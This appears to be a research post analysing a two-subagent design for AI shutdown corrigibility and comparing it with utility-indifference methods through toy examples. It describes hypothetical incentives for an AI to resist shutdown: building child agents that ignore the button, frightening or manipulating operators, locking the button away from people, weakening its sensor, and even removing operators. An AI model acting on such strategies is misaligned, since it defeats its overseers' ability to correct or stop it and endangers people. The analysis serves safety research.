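- The agent must be able to pick one of several policies at random at the start and then stick to it. On the construction site, this condition also allows the die roll that sometimes builds a child agent that ignores the button.

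The theorem describes Pareto-optimal agreements, in which neither subagent can gain without the other losing, but it doesn't show that the subagents will reach one. It also doesn't account for what each side would get if the talks failed. Critch points out that maximising one player's utility with no regard for the other is Pareto-optimal, though no one would expect two nations to agree to it. In the two-subagent design, the veto is supposed to rule out such lopsided plans.

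## How does the design relate to earlier indifference methods?

The two-subagent design closely resembles a method that uses only one agent. Fourteen years before Wentworth and Lorell's proposal, Stuart Armstrong suggested adjusting an AI's utility function so that the AI would gain nothing by influencing one particular event. Other researchers applied the idea to the shutdown button, found problems, and tried to fix them with the do-operator. The resulting objective is nearly the same as the two subagents' objective, except that it has no veto.

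### Paying the agent for being shut down

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI if it turns against people. An AI that prefers not to be blown up must first make sure the detonator won't be used. If it valued being blown up as highly as succeeding, it would probably leave the detonator alone, because a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail.

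Armstrong's adjustment doesn't require anyone to understand what the AI wants. Take an event X that comes out as 0 or 1, such as a quantum measurement that sets off the explosives on a 1. Group all possible worlds by their history up to X. In each group, the worlds where X = 0 keep their utility u, and the worlds where X = 1 get a new one:

v = u - (average u of the group's X = 1 worlds) + (average u of its X = 0 worlds).

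The two halves of each group are now equally good on average, so the agent doesn't care about the odds of X. Armstrong prefers a quantum measurement partly because its odds stay constant. Also, an AI that worked out in advance that X couldn't be 0 would have to divide zero by zero to compute the last term.

A shutdown button is harder to handle than a quantum measurement, because the agent can affect whether people press it. Soares and colleagues adapted the method like this, where a1 is the agent's first action:

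- If the button is unpressed, U = u1.
- If the button is pressed, U = u2 + f(a1), where f(a1) = E[u1 | unpressed; a1] - E[u2 | pressed; a1].

The term f(a1) is the compensation. On the construction site from the earlier example, plain work scores 6 on u1 and 2 on u2, so the compensation is 4 and the agent expects 6 whether or not anyone presses the button. The compensation equalises the two cases for every first action, so the agent picks the one with the highest E[u1 | unpressed; a1]. It won't give up any u1 to change the odds of a press. It also obeys a press, because the compensation is fixed by the time of the second action and the agent can then gain only by maximising u2.

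But the method also compensates the agent for damage the agent itself has done. The child agent that ignores the button scores 10 on u1 and -10 on u2, so building it brings compensation of 20, and the agent expects 10 whether or not the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will accept any loss of u2, however large, for any gain in u1, however small. They consider this hard to fix because the method depends on the compensation. They add that a later version of Armstrong's method avoids the problem but makes the agent act as if it had incorrect beliefs and take bad gambles.

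Their second problem comes from conditioning on an unpressed button. Suppose u1 is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches the coin, its expected u1 is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button on tails. An unpressed button would then always mean heads, so E[u1 | unpressed] would rise to 10, and the agent therefore builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might instead commit to doing something destructive whenever u1 turned out low, so that people would press the button for it.

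### From conditioning to intervening

In an online discussion of the *Corrigibility* paper, a commenter proposed giving the agent credit for both tasks, whatever happens to the button. With a fixed number p between 0 and 1, and everything evaluated at what the agent actually observed, the utility is:

- If unpressed, (1 - p) × u1 + p × (the best u2 it could have achieved).
- If pressed, p × u2 + (1 - p) × (the best u1 it could have achieved).

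Nate Soares replied with a tidier version, which someone later quoted in the discussion under *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*:

- If unpressed, U = u1 + E[u2 | do(pressed)].
- If pressed, U = u2 + E[u1 | do(unpressed)].

The two-subagent design is equivalent to an agent that adds E[u1 | do(unpressed)] and E[u2 | do(pressed)] with equal weights, as long as the button press carries no information about how well things are going. Plain work on the construction site is then worth 6 + 2 = 8 whether or not the button is pressed.

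The coin example shows that the two can value the same action differently. Soares explained that the do-terms are averages computed from the agent's model as it was before the observation. Suppose shutting down is worth 0 and the agent builds the arm. On heads, it gets 10. On tails, the arm presses the button and the agent gets E[u1 | do(unpressed)], which is 5 because the average still includes heads. Building the arm is therefore worth 7.5 and watching is worth 5, so the agent still builds it. A true equal-weight agent would value both at 5.

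The commenter's untidied version avoids this problem because it credits the agent with the u1 available after the coin has landed tails, which is 0, so the arm brings no benefit. Soares had said that he wasn't too confident in the new formula and that it probably had undesirable properties that hadn't been found yet.

The researcher Jessica Taylor took a different route, using a three-sided die. The AI can see whether the button is down, but never sees the die:

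- With a tiny probability ε, the die lands on A, and a hidden mechanism stops the button from going down.
- With the same probability ε, it lands on B, and the mechanism pushes the button down.
- Otherwise it lands on a blank side, and the button works normally.

The AI's utility is q × u1 if the die lands on A, (1 - q) × u2 if it lands on B, and 0 if it lands on the blank side, where q is a number between 0 and 1 that the programmers choose. On average this comes to

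ε × (q E[u1 | do(unpressed)] + (1 - q) E[u2 | do(pressed)]).

The factor of ε doesn't change the AI's choices. The die serves the same purpose as the do-operator, because A and B set the button from outside. The AI needs no false beliefs. It knows the button almost certainly works, but it only cares about the rare worlds where pushing or guarding the button would have no effect.

Once the AI sees an unpressed button, it can rule out B, so only A matters and it maximises u1. If it sees a pressed button, it maximises u2 for the same reason. Until it knows which task it has, it gathers resources and puts off important decisions. With q very close to 1, the result is a variant of utility indifference.

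Taylor concluded that the method fails because the agent would make bad bets about the button and would have a reason to stop people from shutting it down without using the button. Some trouble with bets may be unavoidable, because *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that no agent can robustly satisfy both a weak form of indifference to an event such as shutdown and a condition for making sane bets when the chance of that event is fixed.

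### Why the bargain is almost Taylor's objective

Tom Everitt, who studies indifference methods, remarked under the 2024 proposal that it seemed closely related to Taylor's. Neither proposal derives one from the other, but the first step in the proof of Critch and Russell's theorem gets most of the way. Score each plan by E[u1 | do(unpressed)] for the continuation subagent and E[u2 | do(pressed)] for the shutdown subagent, and plot the plans as points on a graph. If the subagents can choose between plans at random, the Pareto-optimal agreements form the upper-right edge of the reachable points, and each of them maximises

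w E[u1 | do(unpressed)] + (1 - w) E[u2 | do(pressed)]

for some w from 0 to 1. That sum is Taylor's objective with q = w, so any Pareto-optimal agreement is a plan that some version of Taylor's agent would be willing to choose.

The reverse isn't true, because the veto requires both subagents to do at least as well as the default, which rules out part of the edge. On the construction site, the edge runs from plain work, at (6, 2), to building the child agent, at (10, -10). Taylor's agent chooses plain work if q is below 0.75 and the child agent if it is above. At exactly 0.75, both options are worth 5, and so is any gamble between them. The shutdown subagent would veto the child agent at any value of q, although it might accept a small enough chance of building it.

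The veto also makes the design less sensitive to how the programmers scale the two utility functions. If they divided every u2 score by 10, plain work would score 0.2 and the child agent -1. Taylor's agent with q = 0.5 would then build the child agent (worth 4.5 to it) instead of doing plain work (worth 3.1). The shutdown subagent would still veto the child agent, since -1 is worse than the default's 0.

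How much protection this gives depends on the default. If waiting left dangerous machines running and scored -20 on u2, a child agent that scored -10 would count as an improvement.

### Four designs on one construction site

The earlier table of scores is enough to compare the methods directly. Suppose that the chance of a press is 50% unless the AI talks the operators out of it, in which case it is zero. Suppose also that a press says nothing about how well the work is going, so conditioning and intervening give the same scores. Here is what each first action is worth to each single agent:

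| First action | Switching agent | Utility indifference | Taylor's agent, q = 0.5 | Taylor's agent, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain work | 4 | 6 | **4** | 5.6 |
| Talk the operators out of pressing | **5** | 5 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Build a child agent that ignores the button | 0 | **10** | 0 | **8** |

The switching agent, which maximises u1 or u2 depending on whether the button is pressed, persuades the operators not to press it. Persuading them guarantees the agent a utility of 5, while working normally gives it an equal chance of 6 or 2, an expected utility of 4.

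Utility indifference removes the incentive to persuade. The compensation for persuasion is undefined, because a press has become impossible, but the agent never has to provide it. Because the agent ignores the u2 column, it then builds the child agent.

Taylor's agent never prefers persuasion to plain work, whatever the value of q, because plain work is better on both scores. Whether it builds the child agent depends on q.

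The two-subagent agent chooses plain work if it must pick a single row. This matters because Wentworth and Lorell would probably favour the continuation subagent in the bargaining. In Taylor's method, the natural way to do that is to raise q, and q = 0.9 produces the child agent. The veto lets the programmers favour u1 without accepting every resulting loss of u2.

### What each kind of indifference guarantees

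Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, compare the two methods in a more general model of shutdown. They call Taylor's method causal indifference. They define a property called shutdown instructability, which has three parts:

- **Obedience.** The AI and any child agents shut down if someone asks, even in situations where nobody would normally ask.
- **Vigilance.** The person asks for a shutdown whenever the available information suggests that it would be better than letting the AI continue.
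- **Caution.** Shutting the AI down would not leave people worse off, on average, than some neutral level. Without this condition, an AI could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

An agent with this property is provably beneficial, meaning that the person's expected utility is at or above the neutral level. A weaker version of the property requires obedience only in situations that actually come up.

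Utility indifference achieves the weaker version under strong assumptions. One is that the AI and its child agents can still shut down after whichever first action the method leads the AI to choose. This assumption fails at the construction site, where the method leads the AI to build a child agent that nobody can stop.

Causal indifference achieves the full version and requires only that some way of acting keeps shutdown possible. The AI has a reason to find that way of acting because part of its objective is evaluated as if a shutdown request will come. This is why Carey and Everitt say that causally indifferent agents don't create child agents that resist shutdown.

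The result at q = 0.9 is consistent with their theorem, which lets the programmers set the size of the penalty. Their version gives u1 and u2 equal weight, and u2 is just a penalty of k for failing to shut down. Under the theorem, the method works for some k, provided that the AI behaves well enough whenever k is large. Raising k has the same effect as lowering q, so the agent with q = 0.9 has too small a penalty.

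Programmers couldn't fix the two-subagent design by raising k, because rescaling u2 doesn't change what the shutdown subagent will veto. They might not need to if u2 is a penalty of this kind and the default always leads to a proper shutdown after a press. The default would then get the best possible score, 0, and the shutdown subagent would veto any plan with even a small chance of failing to shut down. But a default this good breaks one of Wentworth and Lorell's assumptions, and the subagent would have no reason to agree to any work.

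Carey and Everitt have to assume vigilance for both methods, because an indifferent agent has no particular reason to inform people about whether to press the button, though it has no reason to deceive them either. The two-subagent design probably shares this gap. If the building's foundations were cracking, neither subagent would expect a warning to affect the button, so they would warn the operators only if u1 or u2 rewarded the warning for some other reason.

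### The dispute over Holtman's car factory

A commenter on the 2024 proposal asked whether Wentworth knew that someone had already solved the problem with a single agent. The commenter was referring to Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), which claims to meet all five formal requirements that Soares and colleagues set.

Holtman simulates an agent that runs a car factory. At each step it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car is worth 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and -2 afterwards. An electric car is always worth 1. People will press the button after six steps, but the agent can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

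Without a correction, the agent lobbied for a later press in every simulation where lobbying had an effect. Holtman then added a correction term, which the agent receives when the press happens. The term equals the value of continuing under the old rewards minus the value of continuing under the new ones, so it works much like f(a1) but over many steps. With this term, the agent stopped lobbying.

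The correction also makes the agent plan as if the button didn't matter. In one simulation, the agent could predict the press exactly, but it still spent the last step before the press improving its petrol production and never got to use the improvement.

Holtman also let the agent build a second petrol line, run by a child agent. One version of the child agent stops when the main agent sends it a signal, and the other never stops. They cost the same, and an agent with only the correction term was indifferent between them. Holtman had already added a penalty because such an agent wouldn't give up even one car to protect equipment it would need after the press. The penalty is 10,000 for every step at which an agent with the new rewards couldn't earn at least 5 from then on. With both the correction term and the penalty, the agent built the line that could stop.

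Wentworth spent about an hour on the paper and concluded that the method basically doesn't work. He argued that before the button is pressed, the agent acts as if it will keep maximising the old rewards forever, so it has no reason to make its successors stoppable. He suspected a mistake in a proof that the agent will protect its post-press rewards from being changed. The commenter replied that the full agent clearly chooses the stoppable line in the simulations, so anyone who disagreed should look for a bug or work out an example.

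Wentworth and the commenter also disagreed about the general approach. Wentworth thought Holtman kept adding patches that wouldn't generalise, and that the extra timesteps and recursive definitions made failures harder to see than in the 2015 model. The commenter found the proofs intuitive and thought starting again from the 2015 model was wasteful.

The commenter offered to program any counterexample Wentworth could describe, and he suggested a simple one. The agent makes a single choice, at the start, between two machines. One makes a petrol car at every step forever. The other makes petrol cars until someone presses the button, and then switches to electric cars. Wentworth predicted that an agent with only the correction term would actively prefer the machine that ignores the button. He expected the same of the full agent, but with less confidence.

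This test is small enough to work out by hand. The calculation uses Holtman's settings, in which each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, and assumes that the button is pressed after six steps and the machines run forever. After the press, the correction term brings the agent's total up to what the old rewards would give it from the same state. In that state the button is already down, so one machine is making electric cars, worth 1 each, while the other is still making petrol cars, worth 2 each under the old rewards.

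| | Machine that ignores the button | Machine that switches |
|---|---|---|
| Value with the correction term only | 20 | About 14.7 |
| Total penalty in the full agent | About 100,000 | About 41,000 |
| Which agent prefers it | The agent with only the correction term | The full agent |

Wentworth was right about the correction term on its own. Holtman's simulation showed indifference because its child agent waits for a signal from the main agent, and a main agent that still had the old rewards would never send one, so it loses nothing if the child is able to stop. A machine that reads the button directly stops making petrol cars, and the agent counts that as a loss.

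The penalty reverses the result for the full agent, so Wentworth's more tentative prediction seems to be wrong, at least with these settings. The machine that ignores the button gets the penalty at every step, while the other machine stops getting it shortly before the press.

This penalty serves much the same purpose as the shutdown subagent's veto. Both set a minimum for how well the AI must be able to do once someone has pressed the button. In Holtman's design, the programmers choose the minimum, and the agent could still go below it for a large enough reward. In the two-subagent design, the minimum is whatever the default would achieve.

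Neither minimum covers harms that the shutdown goal leaves out. Holtman gives the example of a child agent that makes only petrol engines. The post-press rewards count finished cars, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to make this child agent stoppable. Holtman expects that a capable agent would usually want to be able to stop and redirect its child agents anyway, because its plans might change. That seems plausible for an agent that is unsure what it will need later, but it is much weaker assurance than the proofs provide for the rest of the design.

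## Does the agent have a reason to influence the button or the people who press it?

The two-subagent design takes its approach to manipulation from the indifference methods and shares some of their known problems. Wentworth's test for manipulation in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* is that the agent shouldn't give up anything to get the button pressed or to keep it unpressed.

An agent can pass this test and still be careless with its button. *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, an online post, describes a similar design with a single agent. That agent ignores a hand moving towards the button and switches off when the button is pressed. It makes no serious effort to press the button itself, but it wouldn't avoid standing on a button left on the floor. An agent could also pass the test while manipulating its operators for some other reason, which is the more serious problem.

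### Tying bad luck to the button

In the paperclip lottery described earlier, both subagents gained from controlling the button after a win if they used ordinary conditioning, but neither gained if they used the do-operator. The AI could not influence whether it won. An outcome pump is a more active version of the same trick, in which the agent arranges for bad results to coincide with an event it treats as impossible.

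The arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails is an outcome pump. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online resources for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a version without the arm. An AI that is certain nobody can press its button terrifies its users whenever it has a setback, so that setbacks go together with button presses. Since the AI thinks presses can't happen, it concludes that setbacks can't happen either. Yudkowsky and Soares have seen this failure in some of the clever solutions people have proposed to them.

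The continuation subagent is also certain that the button will stay unpressed, so it looks like another case of this. A commenter on *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, which reprints those resources, had the same first impression, but added that the do-operators seemed to avoid the problem and asked what Yudkowsky or Soares thought. Wentworth had already answered a similar question under the 2024 proposal, saying that an outcome pump needs a mechanism that causes button presses, and that both subagents plan as if there were no such mechanism.

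For example, suppose a job is worth 10 units of u1 if it goes well and 0 if there is a setback, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If the AI doesn't interfere, the operators press the button for reasons unrelated to how the job goes. By giving up 1 unit of u1, the AI can arrange things so that every setback frightens them into pressing the button and nothing else makes them press it.

| How the continuation subagent calculates u1 | Just work | Frighten the operators after every setback |
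|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on an unpressed button | 5 | 9 |
| Using do(unpressed) | 5 | 4 |

An unpressed button is evidence that there was no setback if the AI uses conditioning. Under the do-operator, setbacks still happen half the time, so the AI gains nothing from the 1 unit it spends. The shutdown subagent also gains nothing from the scheme, because it expects a press whether or not the operators are frightened.

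The do-operator blocks outcome pumps, but it does this by having the continuation subagent plan for a strange world in which even terrified operators don't press the button. Several of the remaining problems come from planning for that world.

### Bets that give the AI a reason to frighten people

Taylor pointed out, first about her own method and then about the 2024 proposal, that the agent will treat the state of the button as unrelated to whether people want to press it, so anyone who knows the two are related can win money by betting against the agent.

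Suppose there is an even chance that the operators will want to press the button, and a bookmaker sells a ticket that pays £100 if the button's state doesn't match their wishes. The continuation subagent is sure that the button will stay unpressed, so it thinks the ticket pays if the operators want to press it. The shutdown subagent is sure that the button will be pressed, so it thinks the ticket pays if they don't want to press it. Both value the ticket at £50 and would pay £40 for it, even though it is worth almost nothing as long as the button works.

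Wentworth didn't consider such losses fatal, since he expects agents that accept correction to be inefficient in some ways. That would be reasonable if the AI lost only money. But Wentworth and Lorell also worried that bets with outsiders might give the AI an incentive to influence the button, and such a bet isn't hard to construct.

Suppose a ticket takes 1 unit of u1 up front and returns 10 if the operators want to press the button but it stays unpressed. On the construction site, plain work scores 6 on u1 and 2 on u2. Suppose also that frightening the operators lowers both u1 and u2 by 1 and raises the chance that they want to press the button from 50% to 90%.

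| First action | u1 under do(unpressed) | u2 under do(pressed) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain work, no ticket | 6 | 2 |
| Buy the ticket and do plain work | 10 | 2 |
| Buy the ticket and frighten the operators | 13 | 1 |

The shutdown subagent expects a press, so it thinks the ticket will never pay out. It would rather not spend effort on frightening anyone, but it has no reason to use its veto, because its score would be 1 instead of the default's 0. If the continuation subagent has most of the bargaining power, the AI will probably buy the ticket and frighten the operators. They will then press the button, so the ticket will pay nothing. A competitor who wanted the AI shut down could sell it tickets like this at very little risk.

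Wentworth's first idea for a patch was to add a third subagent that doesn't care what the AI does and only tries to make money in the AI's internal betting market. It would use the AI's ordinary model of the world, in which people's wishes cause button presses. It would sell the £100 ticket for pennies, so the AI would have no reason to pay a bookmaker £40. Wentworth didn't know whether the patch would give the AI a new reason to influence the button, and had no good argument either way.

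The agent could have a reason to influence the operators in at least one case, which is when its subagents trade at prices that depend on what the operators are likely to do. Suppose the third subagent sells tickets that pay 1 if the button stays unpressed, and sets the price at the true probability of that outcome. The continuation subagent thinks these tickets are certain to pay, so it wants to buy them at the lowest price it can. If the true probability is 50%, each ticket costs 0.5. If the AI first frightens the operators and the probability falls to 10%, each ticket costs 0.1, so the continuation subagent has a reason to frighten them before it buys. The shutdown subagent wants to buy the opposite tickets, so it would rather keep the operators calm. The third subagent has no preferences about any of this.

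Market rules might prevent this, for example by setting all prices before the AI acts. But the impossibility proof about indifference and sane betting is a reason to doubt that any fix will fully solve the problem.

### Operators with a backup plan

The AI can have the same kind of incentive without a bookmaker. Taylor's second objection to her own method was that if people press the button and it doesn't go down, they will try to stop the AI some other way, such as with bombs. Her agent cares about worlds where the button stays up however hard anyone pushes it. In those worlds the bombs threaten u1, so the agent prefers a policy that stops people from using them, for instance through psychological manipulation.

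The continuation subagent has the same problem. Suppose again that there is an even chance the operators will want to press the button, and that if they do and it doesn't respond, they blow up the construction site and u1 falls to 0. Plain work is then worth 3 to the continuation subagent instead of 6. If persuading the operators uses up 1 unit of utility and cuts the chance that they want the AI stopped to 10%, persuasion is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The shutdown subagent expects the button to work, so it expects no bombs. It prefers plain work, at 2, to persuasion, at 1, but again it has no reason to veto persuasion.

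In reality the button works, so the operators would never have needed the bombs. But if the AI talks them out of wanting to stop it, they won't press the button either, and the AI will have prevented a press without expecting to affect the button.

With these numbers, the continuation subagent prefers persuasion if there is more than a 40% chance that the operators would use bombs after a failed press. If the AI is so persuasive that talking takes only 0.01 units, the threshold drops to about 0.4%. Almost any group of operators would exceed that threshold, since people who badly want a machine to stop will usually try unplugging it.

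Taylor considered telling people not to use bombs if the button fails, but called this brittle and unrealistic. It would also leave them without a backup if the button really did break.

The result depends on how the subagents bargain. Nash bargaining would choose plain work, with a product of 3 × 2 = 6, over persuasion, with a product of 4.5 × 1 = 4.5, but persuasion becomes more likely as the bargain shifts in favour of the continuation subagent. Programmers could also write u2 so that manipulating people scores below the default, and the shutdown subagent would then veto it. This has the same problem as a penalty for tampering, because the continuation subagent would have a reason to look for methods that u2 didn't count as manipulation.

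The do-operators make both subagents ignore their influence on the button itself, but nothing in the design makes them ignore the other ways people can respond to an AI that worries them. This seems to be the most serious objection to the claim that the AI won't manipulate its button.

### Guarding the button from its operators

The proposal does not cover maintaining the button, but both subagents want an accurate reading of it, so both would want to repair an unreliable sensor.

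This works for repairs that make every kind of sensor error less common. But making a sensor less sensitive usually gives fewer false alarms, in which the sensor reports a press that never happened, and more missed presses. The continuation subagent is harmed only by false alarms, and the shutdown subagent only by missed presses.

Suppose that a false alarm would make the continuation subagent lose all 6 units it gets from plain work, and that a missed press would take the shutdown subagent from 2 units to -10.

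| Sensor setting | False alarms | Missed presses | u1 under do(unpressed) | u2 under do(pressed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1% | 1% | 5.94 | 1.88 |
| Less sensitive | 0.1% | 10% | 5.99 | 0.80 |

The continuation subagent slightly prefers the less sensitive setting. The shutdown subagent strongly prefers the balanced one, but it would accept either, since both beat the default. A continuation subagent with enough bargaining power could therefore get a button that fails one time in ten. It couldn't disconnect the sensor, because the shutdown subagent would score -10 and veto the plan.

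Wanting an accurate reading also gives the subagents a reason to keep people away from the button. The commenter who raised the paperclip lottery noted that neither subagent has any reason to let people reach it, because both assume that the button either presses itself or doesn't. People could only interfere with the reading, by cutting the wires or standing between the button and the camera. The commenter thought that both subagents would very much like to keep the button in a high-security vault, surrounded by sensors and with no humans inside.

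Neither subagent would veto a vault that keeps people away from the button, because neither expects to lose anything by it. The AI would still monitor the button carefully and shut down if it were pressed, but nobody would be able to press it, even though preventing a press would not be the AI's reason for locking people out.

The bomb and vault examples suggest that the AI could also have positive reasons to get rid of the operators, since dead operators can't blow up the construction site or block the camera. That would be worse than the AI not caring whether it kills them as a side effect.

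Any protection has to come from the two utility functions. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a goal of shutting down "with a minimum of further side effects". If u2 counted harm to people as a side effect, including harm done before the press, killing the operators would presumably score far below the default and the shutdown subagent would veto it. The design would then depend even more on u2. Another commenter on the proposal couldn't see how to write utility functions that would keep the AI from disempowering people.

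### Moving the intervention from the button to the wish

Both the bombs and the vault arise because the do-operator cuts the link between what people want and what happens to the button. An obvious response is to intervene on people's wish to press the button instead.

*Stop button*, an earlier online post, does this with a single AI. The AI aims to be stopped if people try to press the button at some point, and to do its ordinary task if nobody ever does. It plans as if nothing it does can affect which case it is in. People's wishes are then useful to it as evidence of what it should be doing. In the discussion, the post's author suggested that the idea might need to be combined with something like Wentworth's work on subagents.

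In a two-subagent version, the continuation subagent would plan as if nobody will want to press the button, and the shutdown subagent would plan as if the operators will want to. This solves the problem of the bombs, because the continuation subagent no longer expects to face angry operators whose button doesn't work. It also gives the shutdown subagent a reason to object to the vault, because if people want to press the button but can't get to it, the AI may never learn that it should shut down.

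In general, the AI has a reason to look after whatever carries information from the point of the intervention to its own decisions, but no such reason to look after anything before that point.

| What the do-operator sets | What the AI has a reason to maintain | What it can lose without minding |
|---|---|---|
| The signal that reaches the AI | Nothing outside itself | The wire, the button and people's access to it |
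| The button | The wire and the sensors | People's access to the button |
| The operators' wish to press | The wire, the button and people's access to it | Whatever helps people decide when to press |

The first row is the worst, and it is where the earlier worry about copies that can't receive the signal would apply.

The option in the third row looks best, but it doesn't always give the AI a reason to keep the operators vigilant. If they are going to want a shutdown regardless of what they know, the AI gains nothing by keeping them informed about its work.

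### Soares's objections

Nate Soares, lead author on the *Corrigibility* paper, argued at length with the post's author about whether this works. In one of his objections to *Stop button*, the AI's ordinary goal happens to call for a machine that kills everyone, so the AI starts setting one up. People see this and want to shut the AI down. It locks the doors to the button and explains that their wish doesn't count. It only cares about wishes that come from outside the normal course of events, and this one was caused in the ordinary way, by people seeing the machine.

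The two-subagent version has a possible answer, because the subagents settle control by contract. If the contract gives the shutdown subagent control whenever the operators want a shutdown, whatever made them want it, the continuation subagent can't keep control by pointing to the cause. The shutdown subagent would also have reasons to oppose the machine and the locked doors beforehand. This depends on wording the contract correctly, which is harder when the condition is what the operators want than when it is whether a button has been pressed.

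Soares's second objection was that the AI would frighten people as an experiment. An AI that doesn't know whether people will ever want to press the button wants to find out as soon as possible, so that it can stop preparing for both cases. It can find out quickly by threatening them. If they will never want to press the button, they will stay calm, however alarming the threat. If they will want to press it at some point, they will probably want to press it right away.

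The two subagents have a reason to run this experiment even though each is already certain which case it is in. Each expects to win their bet, so each wants to settle it early. In the earlier example, slow building is worth 6 to each subagent, and full control is worth 10 to whichever one has it. Suppose they would otherwise have to build slowly while they wait, and frightening people reduces each subagent's payoff by 1. Each then expects 9 from the experiment and 6 from waiting, so both would agree to the experiment. Real operators would respond to a threat by wanting to press the button, so the AI would have caused the wish it was trying to measure.

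This issue doesn't arise in the toy problem when the do-operator sets the button, because the button settles the bet at a fixed time and frightening people reveals nothing about the outcome. So intervening on the wish instead of the button removes one reason to manipulate people but adds this one.

After several rounds, Soares worked out a version that he couldn't immediately break. The AI assumes that some outside factor determines the whole course of people's desire to shut it down, and that its own behaviour never affects that desire. Threatening people would then teach it nothing it couldn't learn by quietly observing them. The AI would have a reason to watch people very closely, which could become invasive, but not to manipulate them. Soares thought this had the core of a good idea, though it did little to make him expect a satisfying solution.

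He also compared it with a variant his colleagues already knew, in which the AI acts as if a hidden variable, unrelated to the button, determines whether it should shut down. The newer version gives the AI a reason to keep its button, but it requires the AI to make a more obviously false assumption, that people's wishes about it don't depend on what it does.

If the AI falsely assumes that its behaviour has no effect on whether people want to shut it down, it will again accept bad bets. Soares noted that anyone could take the AI's money by betting that people will want to shut it down as soon as it starts acting scary. The post adds a more dangerous bet, in which someone offers the AI $100,000 if it does something very unsafe and doesn't get shut down. This looks like easy money to the AI, because it assumes the unsafe action won't make people any more likely to want to shut it down.

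The wish to stop the AI is also harder to define than the button. The post originally distinguished between worlds where "a human" tries to stop the AI and worlds where none does, but its author admitted that, taken strictly, this would let the AI keep running only if all of humanity agreed. Counting only people nearby would be more practical, but it isn't clear what the AI should then do when nobody is nearby.

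## Is the bargain between the subagents stable?

Each subagent accepts any plan it likes at least as much as the default, so the default determines whether they can agree and how much harm their agreement can do.

### When doing nothing is good enough

Wentworth and Lorell rank the choice of default as the most important new problem their design creates. They want a default that isn't too bad by the designers' standards. Doing nothing probably meets that condition, but it also comes close to satisfying a shutdown goal. If no alternative scores higher on u2, the shutdown subagent vetoes them all and the AI never starts work.

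This problem did not arise at the construction site because the machines started without a stop function, so plain work scored 2 on u2 and waiting scored 0. If the machines already have a stop function, the shutdown subagent has nothing to gain, and a month of work can only add things that might go wrong at a shutdown. If plain work now scores -0.5 on u2 and still scores 6 on u1, the shutdown subagent vetoes it and the AI waits.

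A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* suggested keeping "do nothing" as the default and adding an extra action: do nothing and give the shutdown subagent a reward of 1. The default would then no longer be that subagent's best outcome. By itself, this only gives the AI a second way to be idle, since plain work still scores below the default. But the continuation subagent can veto the bonus unless it gets some chance of work in return, so the two could agree to choose randomly between working and idling with the bonus. The shutdown subagent would accept up to a two-thirds chance of work, where its expected reward equals the default's (2/3 × -0.5 + 1/3 × 1 = 0).

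The problem is that the shutdown subagent would also accept other actions in exchange for the bonus. For each action, the table shows the highest probability it would accept if the AI otherwise idled with the bonus. The child agent that ignores the button still scores 10 on u1 and -10 on u2.

| Bonus | Largest chance of plain work | Largest chance of the child agent | Which deal the continuation subagent prefers |
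|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | Neither is available |
| 1 | 67% | 9% | Plain work |
| 10 | 95% | 50% | Plain work |
| 100 | 99.5% | 91% | The child agent |

A small bonus can leave the AI idle a third of the time, and a large one makes it worthwhile to create child agents. With these scores, the switch comes at a bonus of 13.75, but the programmers couldn't calculate that figure without knowing how u2 scores plans they haven't thought of. The bonus also gives up one of the veto's advantages. Multiplying u2 by 100 changes nothing under the veto, but it would make a bonus of 1 a hundred times less important.

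The programmers could choose a worse default instead, to leave room for improvement, but a bad enough default makes the child agent look acceptable. They need a default that scores below useful work on u2 and above every dangerous plan, and doing nothing may not be in that range.

### Spending now to gain later

Another commenter asked whether the veto would block every long-term investment. In the commenter's example, the default yields 0 at every step. Investing yields -1 at the first step and 10 at every later step, as long as nobody shuts the AI down. If an early shutdown is unlikely, people will usually want the AI to invest. But the shutdown subagent is sure that the shutdown will come at the second step. If it uses the same payoffs, it expects -1 from investing and 0 from the default before the shutdown, so it vetoes the investment.

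Wentworth replied that the shutdown subagent needn't use the same numbers. The -1 and the 10s are scores for the ordinary task, and u2 is a separate function that may assign the same actions unrelated scores.

This answers the example, which works only if u2 copies u1 until shutdown. It doesn't fully answer the worry, because investments often complicate shutdown too. For example, an AI told to stop would have to make a half-assembled crane safe. A sensible u2 would probably score many investments slightly below waiting.

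The continuation subagent can still get such a plan accepted by adding something that the shutdown subagent wants. If assembling the crane lowers u2 by 1 and giving the machines a stop function raises it by 2, the combined plan scores 1 and is accepted. Promises about the second action don't help, because the button bet already gives the shutdown subagent everything it expects to want there.

Plain work gains 2 units of u2 over waiting, so the continuation subagent can use up to 2 units on cranes or on the gamble from the original example, in which the AI builds the child agent if a die lands on six.

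### Threatening to veto

The continuation subagent's bargaining power determines how much of that budget it can spend. Wentworth and Lorell would probably give it most of the power, but a commenter didn't see what that could mean when each subagent has a true veto. Whatever shares the programmers assign, either subagent could demand an equal share and threaten to veto everything else. Whether the threat is worth making depends on how that subagent expects the other to respond.

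Economists have a way to combine a veto with unequal power. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs 2008) describes an alternating-offers game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide something, and each can always refuse the other's proposal. In the game's standard solution, the second player accepts the first offer, and the size of that offer depends on how patient the players are. The programmers could therefore favour the continuation subagent by making it more patient in the negotiation.

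That solution ignores threats that a player wouldn't want to carry out when the time came. A player can make such threats credible by binding itself in advance. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) model negotiations in which each player can do this at the start of every round by declaring that it will reject any proposal below a threshold it chooses.

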